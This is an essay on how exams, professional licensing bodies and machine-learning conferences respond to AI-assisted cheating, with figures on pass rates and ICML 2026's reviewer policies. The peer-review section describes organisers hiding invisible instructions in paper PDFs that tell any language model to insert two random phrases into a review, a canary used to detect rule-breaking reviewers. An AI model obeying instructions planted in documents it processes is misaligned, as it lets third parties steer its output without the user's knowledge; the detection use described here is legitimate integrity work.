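School teachers can tell more easily than university lecturers whether work is a student's own, because they see the same pupils every week. In the UK, pupils still do coursework in some subjects for GCSEs and A-levels, the main exams at 16 and 18. Updated AI guidance, issued in April 2025 by the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the exam boards, advises schools to have pupils do enough of the work in class, under direct supervision, for teachers to be confident that the rest is the pupils' own. Schools may use AI detectors, but only alongside all the other information they have about a pupil's work.

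Supervising work in class lets schools keep coursework at little extra cost, since the pupils are there anyway. Its weakness is that it relies on teachers to report their own pupils, even though schools are judged by those pupils' results.

Ireland has given coursework more weight. In September 2025 its schools began teaching revised courses for the Leaving Certificate, the exam at the end of secondary school. At least 40% of the marks in these courses come from something other than the final written exam. Teachers' unions objected that AI would make it hard to confirm that pupils' work was their own. The case for the change predates AI and still holds, because a single set of exams puts great pressure on pupils and misses much of what they can do.

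Some American universities have long relied on honour codes, under which students promise not to cheat and teachers leave the room during exams. Stanford's code barred teachers from supervising exams for about a century. In 2023 the university agreed to pilot supervised exams because of worries about cheating that went well beyond AI.

### What supervision costs

The most obvious drawback of these changes is the staff time they require. A 15-minute oral exam for each of 200 students takes 50 hours, not counting the time needed to write questions and make arrangements for students who are ill. Sydney hopes to save time elsewhere by setting fewer assessments and investigating fewer cases of cheating. That is plausible once the new system is running, but in 2025 and 2026 its staff had to relabel every assessment, write plans for every degree and redesign courses while still teaching the old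 ones.

Supervised tests can also be harder on disabled students. Some who benefited from home exams will struggle to travel to a hall or work under time pressure. Universities can offer extra time or a separate room, and did so before the pandemic, but students have to ask for these arrangements. Sydney notes that manufacturers are building AI into glasses and hearing aids, so an invigilator trying to exclude AI may also have to question a student about a device the student needs to take part.

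A two-hour exam cannot test whether a student can plan a long project, find the right sources, or throw away a weak draft and start again. TEQSA warns that universities may fall back on exams because they are familiar, which would make assessment narrower and less fair. Stephenson and Armstrong report that some British universities have already done so. In their survey, 65% of students agreed that assessment had changed a lot in response to AI, and a few complained that exams had simply become harder.

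Open coursework keeps these longer tasks in the degree, but it no longer proves that students can do them alone. Sydney therefore asks students about the work afterwards. A good conversation can show whether students understand an argument and why they rejected the alternatives. It is weaker evidence of whether they could have written it, and it may penalise students who are shy or speaking in a second language.

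The clearest benefit is for students who fear a false accusation. In the British survey, 42% said that the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI, down from 53% a year earlier. One student who had never used AI to write an assignment constantly worried about being flagged. At Sydney, students may use AI on open essays as long as they acknowledge it, so a lecturer who suspects AI help has no ban to enforce. In a supervised exam, evidence of cheating is more likely to be a phone or an earpiece than the student's writing style.

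## Professional licensing exams return to test centres

Clients, employers and patients rely on professional qualifications to judge who is competent, so cheating in a qualifying exam can harm them. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) has about 258,000 members and more than 500,000 students worldwide. It let students take its exams at home for several years, then moved nearly all of them back to test centres in March 2026.

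### How an exam at home works

ACCA introduced remote exams so that students could keep qualifying during Covid-19 lockdowns, according to City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears*. Candidates work at home while cameras and software monitor them.

The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) still offers remote exams. Under its published arrangements for the Professional and Advanced exams, it films each candidate from the front with a webcam and from the side with a phone, and records the screen. Candidates must sit alone in a quiet room with the door closed and a clear desk. They can take a five-minute toilet break after the first half hour, but the clock keeps running.

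Remote invigilation involves far more supervision than a university gives a student writing an essay. But the candidate still chooses the room and supplies the computer, and the invigilator can judge only what the cameras and screen recording capture. In a test centre, staff control the room and the equipment.

### ACCA's decision

ACCA offers its introductory exams on demand all year and holds the harder ones in sessions in March, June, September and December. It stopped selling remote places for on-demand exams on 4 November 2025, according to its *Withdrawal of remotely invigilated exams*, though students who had already bought one could use it until it expired. It moved session exams to test centres from March 2026. Students can still take either kind of exam remotely in countries where ACCA has no centre, and its diploma in sustainability stays remote everywhere.

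Helen Brand, ACCA's chief executive, told the Financial Times that cheating methods were advancing faster than the safeguards against them. She said ACCA had worked "intensively" to prevent misconduct, but technology had brought remote testing to a "tipping point", as The Accountant reports.

ACCA also said that it remained confident in its exams, so it may have been acting before it lost control of the problem. In its explanation to students, it gave no figure for how many remote candidates had cheated. PQ magazine's *ACCA withdrawal of remote invigilated exams makes the national newspapers!* (2025) reports that some students thought there had been a lot of cheating, and that one complained that a cheating minority had ruined things for everyone else. These impressions are weak evidence, but ACCA could move the exam without proving that any individual had cheated.

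Brand added that very few high-stakes exams still allowed remote invigilation. This was an exaggeration in December 2025, when ICAEW offered remote exams at every level and about 40% of candidates for the American law school admission test took it remotely.

ACCA argues that holding fewer remote exams will help it keep the remaining ones secure. If a student takes a remote exam in a different country from the one they booked, ACCA cancels the result and gives no refund. It has centres in more than 90 countries and members or students in 180, so the exception could apply in dozens of countries, though probably to few students. Without it, ACCA would have to shut those students out, which it evidently considers worse than the extra risk of cheating.

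### Long journeys and few centres

The move to centres is hardest on students who live far from one. Students told PQ magazine that Northern Ireland had only one centre and that Devon and Cornwall had none. One student faced a 280-mile round trip for each exam. The full qualification takes up to 13 exams, so that student could travel more than 3,600 miles without failing any. Resits would add to that distance, and about half the candidates fail on most of the harder papers.

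Accountancy Age's *Why the ACCA is pulling the plug on the ‘sofa professional’* (2025) describes another student who avoided a six-hour round trip by taking exams at home while pregnant. It also warns employers to budget for travel and hotels, and for trainees missing a whole day of work for an exam instead of a few hours.

ACCA says it will support disabled students in its centres. *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, mentions medical needs as grounds for a remote exam, but ACCA's list of exceptions does not include them. A student who can sit an exam but cannot travel to a centre may therefore get little help from extra time or a separate room.

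Remote exams can exclude disabled people too. In ICAEW's introductory exams, remote candidates must stay in view of the webcam, so anyone whose condition requires them to move around has to use a test centre. An organisation that offers both settings can accommodate more people than one that offers only one.

### What happened to pass rates

Pass rates hardly changed in March 2026, the session some students had said they would watch for a fall. The table compares the first three sessions after the move with the same months a year earlier. Each pass rate is a simple average of the 11 session papers that ACCA reports each time, from taxation to advanced audit.

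| Session | Entrants in 2025 | Entrants in 2026 | Average pass rate in 2025 | Average pass rate in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 90,707 | 92,224 | 47.4% | 47.2% |
| June | 111,639 | 119,662 | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| September | 98,551 | 102,263 | 46.7% | 47.5% |

The 2025 figures come from ACCA's results for March, June and September 2025. The 2026 figures come from its results for March and June 2026, and from *ACCA releases September 2026 exam results* (Umesh, 2026).

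Pass rates for individual papers changed more than the average, but in both directions. Between March 2025 and March 2026, the pass rate in audit and assurance fell from 47% to 43%, while performance management rose from 42% to 45%. PQ magazine's *The ACCA March pass rates are in* (2026) reports that these were the lowest audit result since December 2023 and the highest performance management result since 2010. By June, audit had returned to 47% and performance management had fallen to 41%. The March fall in audit, viewed alone, could have been mistaken for evidence that the centres had exposed a lot of cheating.

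The average pass rates cannot show that there was little cheating, because most students were already using centres. In ACCA's June 2025 results, 2,550 of 35,150 on-demand exams were remote, about 7%. If the share was the same in the session exams and one remote candidate in ten passed only by cheating, stopping all of that cheating would lower the overall pass rate by about 0.7 percentage points, which is less than the average rose between the two Septembers.

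The figures are evidence against very widespread cheating. If half of the remote candidates had been passing only by cheating, the average should have dropped by more than three points, unless the papers became easier or the candidates better at the same time. Some cheats may also have stayed away once they had to go to a centre, in which case they would not have lowered the pass rate.

The on-demand papers, for which ACCA gives the share taken remotely, show a similar pattern. Pass rates in business and technology, financial accounting, management accounting, and law all rose by one to three percentage points between June 2025 and June 2026. Pass rates for two foundation certificates, in audit and financial management, fell by 11 and 16 points, but the rate for a third, in taxation, rose by five. It is hard to say whether such swings are unusual without knowing how many people took these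 certificates.

ACCA could answer the question much better by publishing separate pass rates for remote and centre candidates. Better still, it could compare the later centre results of students who had passed papers remotely with those of students who had similar earlier marks but had always used centres.

The number of entrants rose in all three sessions, so the move did not cause an obvious fall in demand, but a growing total can hide people who gave up because of the journey. Some students may also have hurried to finish their exams at home before the change. In its December 2025 results, ACCA described the last session before the change as its largest since December 2021, with 137,609 exams, though it did not link this to the end of remote testing.

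### The law school test

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, made the same move a few months after ACCA. Since August 2026, almost everyone has had to take the LSAT's multiple-choice part in a test centre. AI was not the main reason for the change, which the ABA Journal links to a 2025 scandal over services that helped people cheat on the remote test in mainland China. *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, Krinsky's announcement for LSAC, does not mention AI.

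LSAC gave some evidence that remote tests caused more problems. It can delay releasing a score while it investigates a suspected problem with the test. Remote candidates were about 40% of the total but accounted for most of these holds, so they were more than 1.5 times as likely as candidates in centres to have a score held. A hold is not a finding of guilt, and the gap may partly reflect closer scrutiny of remote tests. Krinsky also reports that most of the people who couldn't finish because of technical or other problems were testing remotely, which is a reason to prefer centres even if nobody cheats.

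LSAC planned exceptions for distance and disability. According to LSAC's *LSAT Remote Testing and Distance Exceptions*, candidates in the US and Canada can apply to test remotely if they live more than 180 miles or three hours' drive from a centre with space. In LSAC's *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026), its operations director, Jackie Kumaran, says that 99.7% of domestic candidates in November 2025 lived within three hours of a centre and 93% within one hour. Nearly 7% therefore lived between one and three hours away and will usually have to travel. The ACCA student with the 280-mile round trip, 140 miles each way, would probably be in this group too.

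LSAC also lets some disabled candidates test remotely when their arrangements would disturb other people in a centre, such as when a human reader has to speak aloud during the test. Krinsky writes in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle* that a person will watch every remaining remote test live. This is much easier for LSAC to do for a small group than for 40% of its candidates.

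Critics worry that compulsory centres will narrow access to law school. Ms. JD's *No Room for Flexibility* points to the first remote LSAT, in May 2020. The number of Black applicants was 5.3% below the previous year's level before that test, and 1.5% below after the scores came out. But during lockdowns the realistic alternative to a remote test was often no test, so these figures do not show how many people a centre an hour away would put off in 2026. Registrations for the first test under the new rule were about 5% higher than a year earlier.

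The LSAT should eventually provide better evidence about past cheating than ACCA's pass rates, because many more of its candidates had tested remotely. Mike Spivey, an admissions consultant, told the ABA Journal it would be interesting to see how many people still reach the top scores. A sharp fall in that number would suggest that some of the earlier scores were false, though LSAC would have to check whether the mix of candidates had changed.

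### Bodies that kept remote exams

ICAEW still lets students take its introductory exams at home or at a test centre. Its *Exam centre versus remote invigilation* (July 2026) advises students to pick whichever suits them and says the choice makes the exams more accessible. Remote slots are often available on the same day or the next, while centres in busy cities may have a longer wait.

ICAEW says that results from remote and test-centre exams are comparable, and that a committee checks them after every session of the higher-level exams. Comparable results suggest that cheating is not widespread, but, as with ACCA's averages, a few remote cheats would barely change them. If weaker students tend to choose remote exams, cheating could even make the two groups' results more alike. ICAEW said in 2024 that reports of cheating were still rising.

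The Association of Taxation Technicians, another British body, also kept its online exams. According to Kingsley Napley, the association explicitly banned AI in its rules, requires webcam monitoring, and can disqualify candidates who break the rules. The ban's success still depends on the kind of monitoring that ACCA decided not to rely on.

American physical therapists have to take their licensing exam in person, so the Federation of State Boards of Physical Therapy (FSBPT), which runs it, did not need to change anything when chatbots arrived. In *AI ChatGPT and Licensing Exams*, the federation considered it unlikely that someone who knew little about the subject would pass with help from GPT-4. Models have improved so much since then that this is no longer a safe assumption. The federation's other point, that candidates could not feasibly use a chatbot in a secure test centre, still holds.

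### What the British regulator wants

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, called cheating in professional exams a "live" issue in 2022. It told seven large audit firms to strengthen their precautions against it, City AM reports. The law firm Kingsley Napley expects the FRC to keep examining how firms and professional bodies protect their exams.

The FRC does not appear to require test centres. ICAEW continues to offer remote exams, and ACCA says its regulators fully endorse the procedures for the remote exams it still runs.

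Much of the cheating that worried regulators was on tests that accounting firms gave their own staff, and it did not involve chatbots. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, agreed in 2022 to pay $100 million to US regulators after staff cheated on an internal ethics exam and the firm misled investigators. KPMG paid $25 million in 2024 over staff in the Netherlands who had shared answers, according to Accountancy Age. ACCA can require its own students to sit exams in a hall, but this does not prevent cheating on firms' internal tests.

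### Passing without AI, working with it

A supervised exam can establish that a candidate answered the questions without AI, but it is weaker evidence of how well that person will do a job that involves AI every day. Accountancy Age notes the irony that ACCA's students will study AI for an exam in which they may not use it.

ACCA is redesigning its qualification for the first time in a decade and plans to introduce the new version in 2027, with more coverage of AI, blockchain and data science. Brand says that new modules, unlike "a static exam", will use simulations that change as students work, so that students have to apply professional scepticism, the habit of questioning evidence.

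PQ magazine's *CIMA syllabus updates for GenAI* reports that CIMA, a body for management accountants, has included questions on generative AI in one of its strategic-level papers since January 2026 and added the subject to its strategic case study in May. But knowing about AI is different from working well with it, since a candidate could explain that language models make mistakes and still miss a false figure in a model's draft accounts.

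The best argument for testing people unaided is that they need their own knowledge to check what AI tells them. An auditor who doesn't understand how a company should record a sale cannot tell whether a model has recorded it correctly. People also keep their qualifications for decades, and the tools will change many times in that period. A client may also need an answer in a meeting or when the software is down.

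An exam that allows AI may also end up measuring the AI instead of the candidate. AtCoder banned AI from its algorithm contests after models became able to solve the problems alone, and accountancy exams could face the same problem. If a model can answer most of a paper on its own, a candidate who knows almost nothing might pass by copying its answers, and the exam would no longer protect the public.

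However, an exam without the usual tools may fail people who would do the job well and pass people who are merely good at remembering. Doctors made this complaint long before ChatGPT. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies specialists, responded with a study of more than 800 doctors (ABIM, 2017). It tested what happened when doctors could consult an online medical resource during a secure exam, as they do when treating patients.

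ABIM now also offers certified doctors an open-book assessment outside the test centre. They can consult anything they would use in practice except another person, according to ABIM's *Internal Medicine Board Meeting Summary Spring 2026* (2026). But they may not copy a full question and its answer choices anywhere, including into an AI system. This rule resembles AtCoder's early ban on pasting problems into a chatbot. ABIM cites copyright and its code of conduct, and it also has an interest in keeping its questions from leaking.

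ABIM looks for statistical signs that people have shared questions or seen them in advance. It has temporarily suspended a small number of doctors from the assessment and invalidated the results of even fewer, who must now take a supervised exam instead. Most doctors therefore keep the convenience of the open-book format, and ABIM needs to supervise only those it has caught. This is probably safer with people who have already passed a supervised exam than with students who have not.

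OffSec, which certifies computer security specialists, bans AI chatbots in all its exams except OSEE. It compares using a chatbot to getting help from another person. The correspondence chess federation's president had instead grouped chess engines with books. ABIM's rule seems to treat AI more like a book, as long as doctors don't give it the whole question.

The British public finance body CIPFA has a system similar to the University of Sydney's two lanes. It bans AI in live exams and lets students use it in coursework only as a clearly referenced source.

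### A test with an approved AI tool

None of these organisations appears to supply an approved AI model inside the test room. If they did, every candidate would have the same tool regardless of what they could afford, and the organiser could record what each candidate asked. Examiners could then give credit to candidates who noticed the model's mistakes, but not to those who copied them.

An exam that allowed AI would be harder to run than ABIM's experiment with a reference source. A medical reference work supplies facts that a doctor still has to apply to the patient, but a model may supply the whole answer. The organiser would have to try each question on the model many times, and a new version of the model could make last year's standard too easy. Anthropic had to rewrite its hiring test twice for this reason. An accountancy body could not change its exam so freely, because it has to keep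 its standard comparable from one session to the next.

A cheaper method would be to print AI output, such as draft tax advice containing errors, in the exam and ask candidates what is wrong with it. Everybody would see the same draft, without needing a live model. This would test the scepticism that Brand wants, but not whether candidates can ask a model good questions or decide when to use one.

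Licensing bodies could also require two exams, one without AI and one with it. Candidates should then have to pass each separately, as with the University of Sydney's hurdle exams, so that a high mark with AI cannot make up for knowing very little.

Two exams would cost more, and the extra travel would be hardest on students who already travel furthest. A professional body could limit this by holding both exams on the same day, or by adding the AI exam only at the final stage. Before requiring the AI exam, the body should check whether it predicts good work better than the unaided exam does. It could give both exams to a group of newly qualified accountants, then have experienced colleagues who don't know their marks assess their work a year later.

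## Peer review at a machine learning conference

A research conference cannot move its reviewers to a test centre, as a licensing body can with its candidates. Reviewers are mostly unpaid volunteers who read long, confidential papers wherever they work. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let authors and reviewers choose between a ban on language models and a rule that allowed some uses. It also hid a test in the papers to catch people who broke the ban.

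### Who does the reviewing

Peer reviewers judge whether an unpublished paper is correct, new and important. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which review full papers as journals do in other fields. At the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), each paper gets about four reviews. An area chair reads them, leads a discussion among the reviewers and recommends whether to accept the paper.

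Graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of the work of peer review (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*), and they have more of it every year. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, Mao (2026) describes handling 16 papers, more than at any earlier conference, and having to find time for them at weekends.

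ICML gets enough reviewers by making authors review. For each submission, the authors must nominate one of themselves as a "reciprocal reviewer", and anyone with four or more submissions must review or help run the conference, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*. This gives the organisers unusual power over their volunteers, because they can penalise a reviewer who is also an author by rejecting that person's paper.

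### Two policies

In 2025, ICML banned reviewers from using language models. While planning the 2026 conference, its program chairs heard from senior researchers who thought a complete ban was unrealistic, and from others who feared that reviewers would leave the whole review to a model. The chairs decided to offer two policies.

| Use of a language model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the paper or background concepts | Forbidden | Allowed |
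| Finding related work | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Polishing a review that the reviewer wrote | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Summarising the paper | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Suggesting strengths, weaknesses or questions for the authors | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Outlining or writing the review | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Policy A makes an exception for AI that people use inadvertently in search engines and grammar checkers. Policy B lets reviewers give the paper to a model only if the provider does not train on the data and limits how long it stores the data. ICML suggested that reviewers under Policy B question the model while reading, write their summary and judgment without it, and return to it only to polish the text.

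The chairs based the policies on two small surveys of the previous year's reviewers, which Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) describe in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*. The chairs first asked 1,100 people to choose between a partial ban and a permissive rule. Several of the 150 who answered asked why a complete ban was not an option. The chairs then surveyed another 500 people with a complete ban as an option, and 74 answered. As reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred the ban and 30% strongly preferred the permissive rule. As authors, about half wanted people to review their papers without AI.

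Only 74 people answered, so any of these figures could easily be off by ten percentage points, but they still show that either policy alone would have angered many people. About 40% of respondents said a ban on AI writing help would hamper them and might make them opt out of reviewing.

Fewer people wanted the ban when they were actually choosing a policy. Of the main-track papers, 29% required Policy A. Among reviewers, 16% preferred A, 34% preferred B, and half accepted either. Some authors may have decided against requiring Policy A because any of them who also reviewed would then have had to be willing to follow it.

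The chairs assigned papers that required Policy A to Policy A reviewers only. Other papers could get reviewers of both kinds, but each reviewer followed one policy for all their papers. Policy A applied to 63% of reviewers. The rules allowed the chairs to assign Policy A to reviewers who preferred B, but the chairs say they did not do this to anyone who strongly preferred B.

Unlike players in the separate divisions of American correspondence chess, papers under ICML's two policies competed with each other for places at one conference. If reviewers under one policy scored more leniently, the papers they reviewed would have an unfair advantage. The chairs therefore planned to assign some papers and reviewers to policies at random, to check for such a difference and correct it.

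### The hidden phrases

For each paper, the chairs drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000. Before reviewers saw the paper, the chairs added an instruction to its PDF, invisible to a person reading the page, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. They then screened the reviews automatically for each paper's two phrases. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

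A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains more than 14 billion pairs, so the chance of drawing any particular pair is below one in ten billion. The chance that an honest review matches by accident is somewhat higher, because a review may contain several phrases that are in the dictionary. Suppose every honest review contained eight of them. The chance that both of the paper's phrases were among those eight would be

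(8 × 7) / (170,000 × 169,999), or about 1 in 500 million.

Policy A reviewers wrote about 53,000 reviews, so the chance of any accidental match would be about 1 in 10,000. The eight used in this calculation is an invented number, but the result agrees with the chairs' own estimate. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, puts the chance of any wrongful flag at 0.0001.

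This is much better proof than a score from an AI-text detector. A detector that wrongly flagged only one honest text in 10,000 would still flag about five honest reviews out of 53,000. Its error rate would also be measured on other people's writing, and might be higher for someone with an unusual style. The chance of an accidental match depends mostly on the chairs' random draw, which they made without knowing how any reviewer writes. Even if only one reviewer in a thousand had broken the rule, almost every match would be correct. The accused reviewer also has specific evidence to answer, because anyone can see the two phrases in the review.

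A match shows that a model processed the paper and that some of its output reached the review, but not how much the model wrote or whether the reviewer read the paper carefully. A match was enough to establish a violation under Policy A, which forbade any use. It would prove very little under Policy B, which allowed a reviewer to give the paper to a model and then have it polish the review.

The number of matches is only a lower bound on AI use. In the chairs' trials, models did not always follow the hidden instruction. The check also misses AI help that puts neither phrase in the review, such as explaining a difficult theorem. The chairs thought the check might catch only the most careless reviewers.

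### What the chairs found

Agarwal and colleagues report that the check caught 795 reviews by 506 Policy A reviewers, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. The chairs deleted those reviews. For the 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews, the chairs deleted everything they had written and removed them from the pool.

The chairs also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the papers' reciprocal reviewers were among those caught. The papers had 398 reciprocal reviewers in total, so some evidently served for more than one paper. ICML accepted 26.6% of submissions in 2026. If the 497 papers were typical, about 130 of them would otherwise have been accepted.

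The penalties also caused trouble for people who had done nothing wrong. Area chairs had to find new reviewers for papers that had lost a review, and other volunteers had already written full sets of reviews for some of the rejected papers. The chairs warned that reviewers who had just lost their own papers might stop answering messages.

### How many reviewers used AI

After reviewing ended, Kim and colleagues, several of whom had helped run the conference, surveyed reviewers anonymously. They also ran the detector Pangram on 1,000 reviews by people who had been randomly assigned a policy. The survey and the detector gave very different estimates.

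| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers who said they had used a language model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviewers who admitted a use their policy forbade | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written | 52% | 65% |

The survey probably underestimates rule-breaking. Only about 7% of reviewers answered, and the survey left out everyone the chairs had caught. Reviewers who had won the conference's top award made up 41% of respondents but 25% of all reviewers. Pangram's figure may overestimate rule-breaking, because it counts mixed text, and Policy A tolerated inadvertent AI help from a grammar checker.

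Policy A still changed how people reviewed. Among reviewers who would accept either policy, random assignment to Policy A raised the share of reviews that Pangram classed as human-written from 35% to 48%. Of the reviewers who explained why they had not used AI, 62% mentioned the rules. Reviewers who had asked for Policy A also seem to have followed it better than those who merely accepted it. Pangram classed 59% of the first group's reviews as human-written, compared with 47% of the second group's.

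The threat of losing a paper did not deter everyone. The check caught 506 reviewers, nearly 5% of those under Policy A. That was roughly one offender in six if the survey is right about the rest, or about one in eleven if half of all Policy A reviewers broke the rule, as Pangram's figure would suggest. Either way, offenders ran a fairly high risk of losing a paper that may have taken months to write.

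Many of the reviewers who admitted inappropriate or doubtful uses said they had too many papers and too little time. Others had not known where the limit was. Three quarters of the reviewers who used AI said it had saved them time.

ICML told area chairs that they could not use generative AI in their own work "in any form", but almost no one seems to have noticed the rule. Of the area chairs who answered the survey, 47% had used generative AI, and Kim and colleagues write that area chairs received no specific guidance.

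### Whether the policy changed the decisions

Of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed Policy B, the chairs moved a random tenth to Policy A. This let Kim and colleagues test whether the policy affected which papers were accepted.

| Outcome | Moved to Policy A | Left under Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
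| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The policy barely affected scores or decisions. Area chairs rated the reviews of Policy B papers slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. About half of that gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for review length. An earlier experiment had found that people rate reviews higher when they are padded without adding useful information, so the longer reviews may not have been better.

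Papers left under Policy B could also have Policy A reviewers, which would make any difference harder to see. A second comparison avoids this problem by comparing scores given to the same paper. The chairs randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers to one policy or the other, and 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each group. On those papers, the two groups' scores differed by an average of only 0.002 points.

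This is good evidence that ICML treated authors fairly by running both policies at once, but weaker evidence that AI itself makes no difference, because so many people under Policy A used it anyway. By Pangram's measure, the choice of policy affected the writing of about one review in eight. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores runs to about 0.07 points in either direction, so if AI changed the scores in only those reviews, it could have moved each of them by about half a point without the trial detecting it. The survey suggests that the policy had a much larger effect on AI use, in which case the trial would rule out all but small effects on scores.

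### One person's breach and everyone's paper

The penalty for breaking Policy A fell on people who had not broken it. A doctoral student could lose a year's work because a co-author pasted a paper under review into a chatbot. Co-authors could hardly have prevented this, since confidentiality rules meant they were not supposed to see the papers or reviews.

The penalty was also uneven. Of the 506 reviewers caught, 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. They lost their reviews, and some were also removed as reviewers, but none of them lost a paper.

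The chairs' main reply is that these reviewers had explicitly agreed not to use AI. On the review form, they also had to confirm that they had followed their assigned policy and acknowledge that a breach could get their own submissions rejected. Some of those caught wrote to the chairs to accept responsibility.

This is a better reply to the reviewers than to their co-authors, though the co-authors did have some warning. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* says that if reviewers neglect their duties or break the AI policy, the chairs may reject every submission on which they are an author. The chairs rejected only the papers for which the offender was the reciprocal reviewer. In effect, they treated the review as a shared obligation of the paper's authors, owed in return for having their own work reviewed.

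A joint penalty probably deters people, because most would be ashamed if their colleagues lost a publication because of them. It resembles AtCoder's threat to bar whole countries from its programming contests, though the group is much smaller and its members chose to work together. I think a ban on the offender's own future submissions would have been fairer, but it would come later, and a student about to leave research might not worry much about it.

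### Understanding a paper without judging it

Policy B's central distinction is even harder to enforce than Policy A. A reviewer who asks a model what a theorem assumes is trying to understand the paper. If the answer includes a comment that one assumption looks unrealistic, the reviewer has received a criticism without asking for one. Nobody else can see the conversation, and the finished review will look much the same whether or not the reviewer asked for criticism.

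Kim and colleagues found that many Policy B reviewers had used models in ways the policy forbade. About 24% had used a model to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16% to draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% to identify strengths or weaknesses. Another 41% had used one to check whether the paper was technically correct, which the policy did not clearly allow or forbid.

The chairs knew that allowing AI polishing meant giving up some detection tools. They allowed it anyway because about 70% of the people they surveyed expected to use AI this way.

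Agarwal and colleagues admitted in advance that they could not realistically enforce parts of Policy B, including the requirement to use a tool that protects privacy. They said they would trust reviewers to comply, as conferences have always trusted them to keep papers confidential. Their other response was to hold reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews under either policy, so an invented reference or a worthless review can bring a penalty whether or not an AI wrote it.

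One Policy B reviewer argues in *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026* that conferences should get rid of careless reviewers, whatever tools they use, because AI makes careful people somewhat better and careless people much worse. The reviewer, who won the conference's top award, had used AI to check whether papers compared their methods fairly with older ones, and caught problems that a tired person would have missed. The same reviewer then had a paper rejected after a review that listed more than twenty weaknesses, several of them based on misreadings. The reviewer suspected that AI had helped to write that review but had no proof.

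That is attractive because anyone can read a bad review, unlike a private chat. But area chairs would have to read the reviews, and Mao already had 16 papers. Even an expert needs some time to recognise that a fluent review full of plausible objections is bad.

Only 29 of the 723 survey respondents who answered the question said explicitly that likely disobedience would change the policy they preferred, and those 29 disagreed about what to do with unenforceable rules. Some wanted a complete ban because they expected any permitted use to expand gradually. Others wanted broad permission because they thought restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors".

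### What other conferences require

Kim and colleagues also compared the rules at other conferences and journals, which range from complete bans to broad permission.

| What reviewers may use a language model for | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nothing | CVPR 2026, ECCV 2026, AISTATS 2026 |
| Wording only | CHI, *Nature*, *PNAS* |
| Wording and background concepts | NeurIPS 2025, *TMLR* |
| No particular use ruled out, but reviewers must disclose it | ICLR 2026, COLM 2026 |

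Conferences are changing their rules in different directions. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, allowed AI help with wording in 2025 but banned AI models in 2026, while ICML replaced its ban with a choice of policies. Conferences that allow AI also differ on what reviewers may do with it. *Instruction for reviews*, from the robot-learning conference CoRL, lets reviewers brainstorm with AI if they disclose it, but ICML's Policy B forbids such brainstorming.

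NeurIPS, another of the largest machine learning conferences, had three different rules for reviewers' use of AI in 2026. Reviewers in the main track could use only the model NeurIPS had approved, and only on certain papers. Reviewers in the track for evaluations and datasets could not use any model. Reviewers in the track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, had to promise not to write their reviews with AI.

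The main track's approved model is part of an experiment. For each paper, NeurIPS randomly assigns participating reviewers to work alone, with a model and little guidance, or with a model and more structured guidance. It logs all their prompts and the model's responses. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which of these arrangements each reviewer had. The logs could show how reviewers use AI, which ICML had to estimate from surveys and a detector. No results seem to have appeared yet.

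NeurIPS also put hidden instructions in its papers, and some reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, wrote that such a trap "presumes bad faith" and damages the relationship that reviewing depends on. Auer had at first rejected a paper after finding a hidden instruction in it, thinking the authors had planted it to win a good review. He changed his mind after finding one in a second paper.

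Conferences forbid authors to hide such instructions in their papers, so a reviewer who finds the organisers' version may well wrongly blame the authors. The NeurIPS committee says it tells reviewers who report the hidden text not to penalise the paper, but it cannot correct reviewers who notice the text and don't report it.

Nihar Shah, who led the check at ICML, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for it because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI text. That may be true of the people who wrote to him. Several respondents to the ICML survey praised the check but thought it was already obsolete.

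ICLR, a third large machine learning conference, let reviewers use language models for its 2026 conference if they disclosed it, protected the paper's confidentiality and took responsibility for the result. Authors soon complained of poor reviews that AI seemed to have written. ICLR responded by using detectors to pick out suspicious reviews, then asking area chairs to look for concrete faults such as false claims or invented references. ICLR publishes reviews and discussions, so outsiders also analysed them in bulk, and the organisers thanked them.

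ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* now requires reviewers who use a model to write or edit any part of a review to also submit their own original assessment, written without AI, and their exchanges with the model. The paper's authors will not see this material, but the senior chairs may. A large mismatch between the original and the final review counts as misrepresentation, and the conference may reject all of the reviewer's papers.

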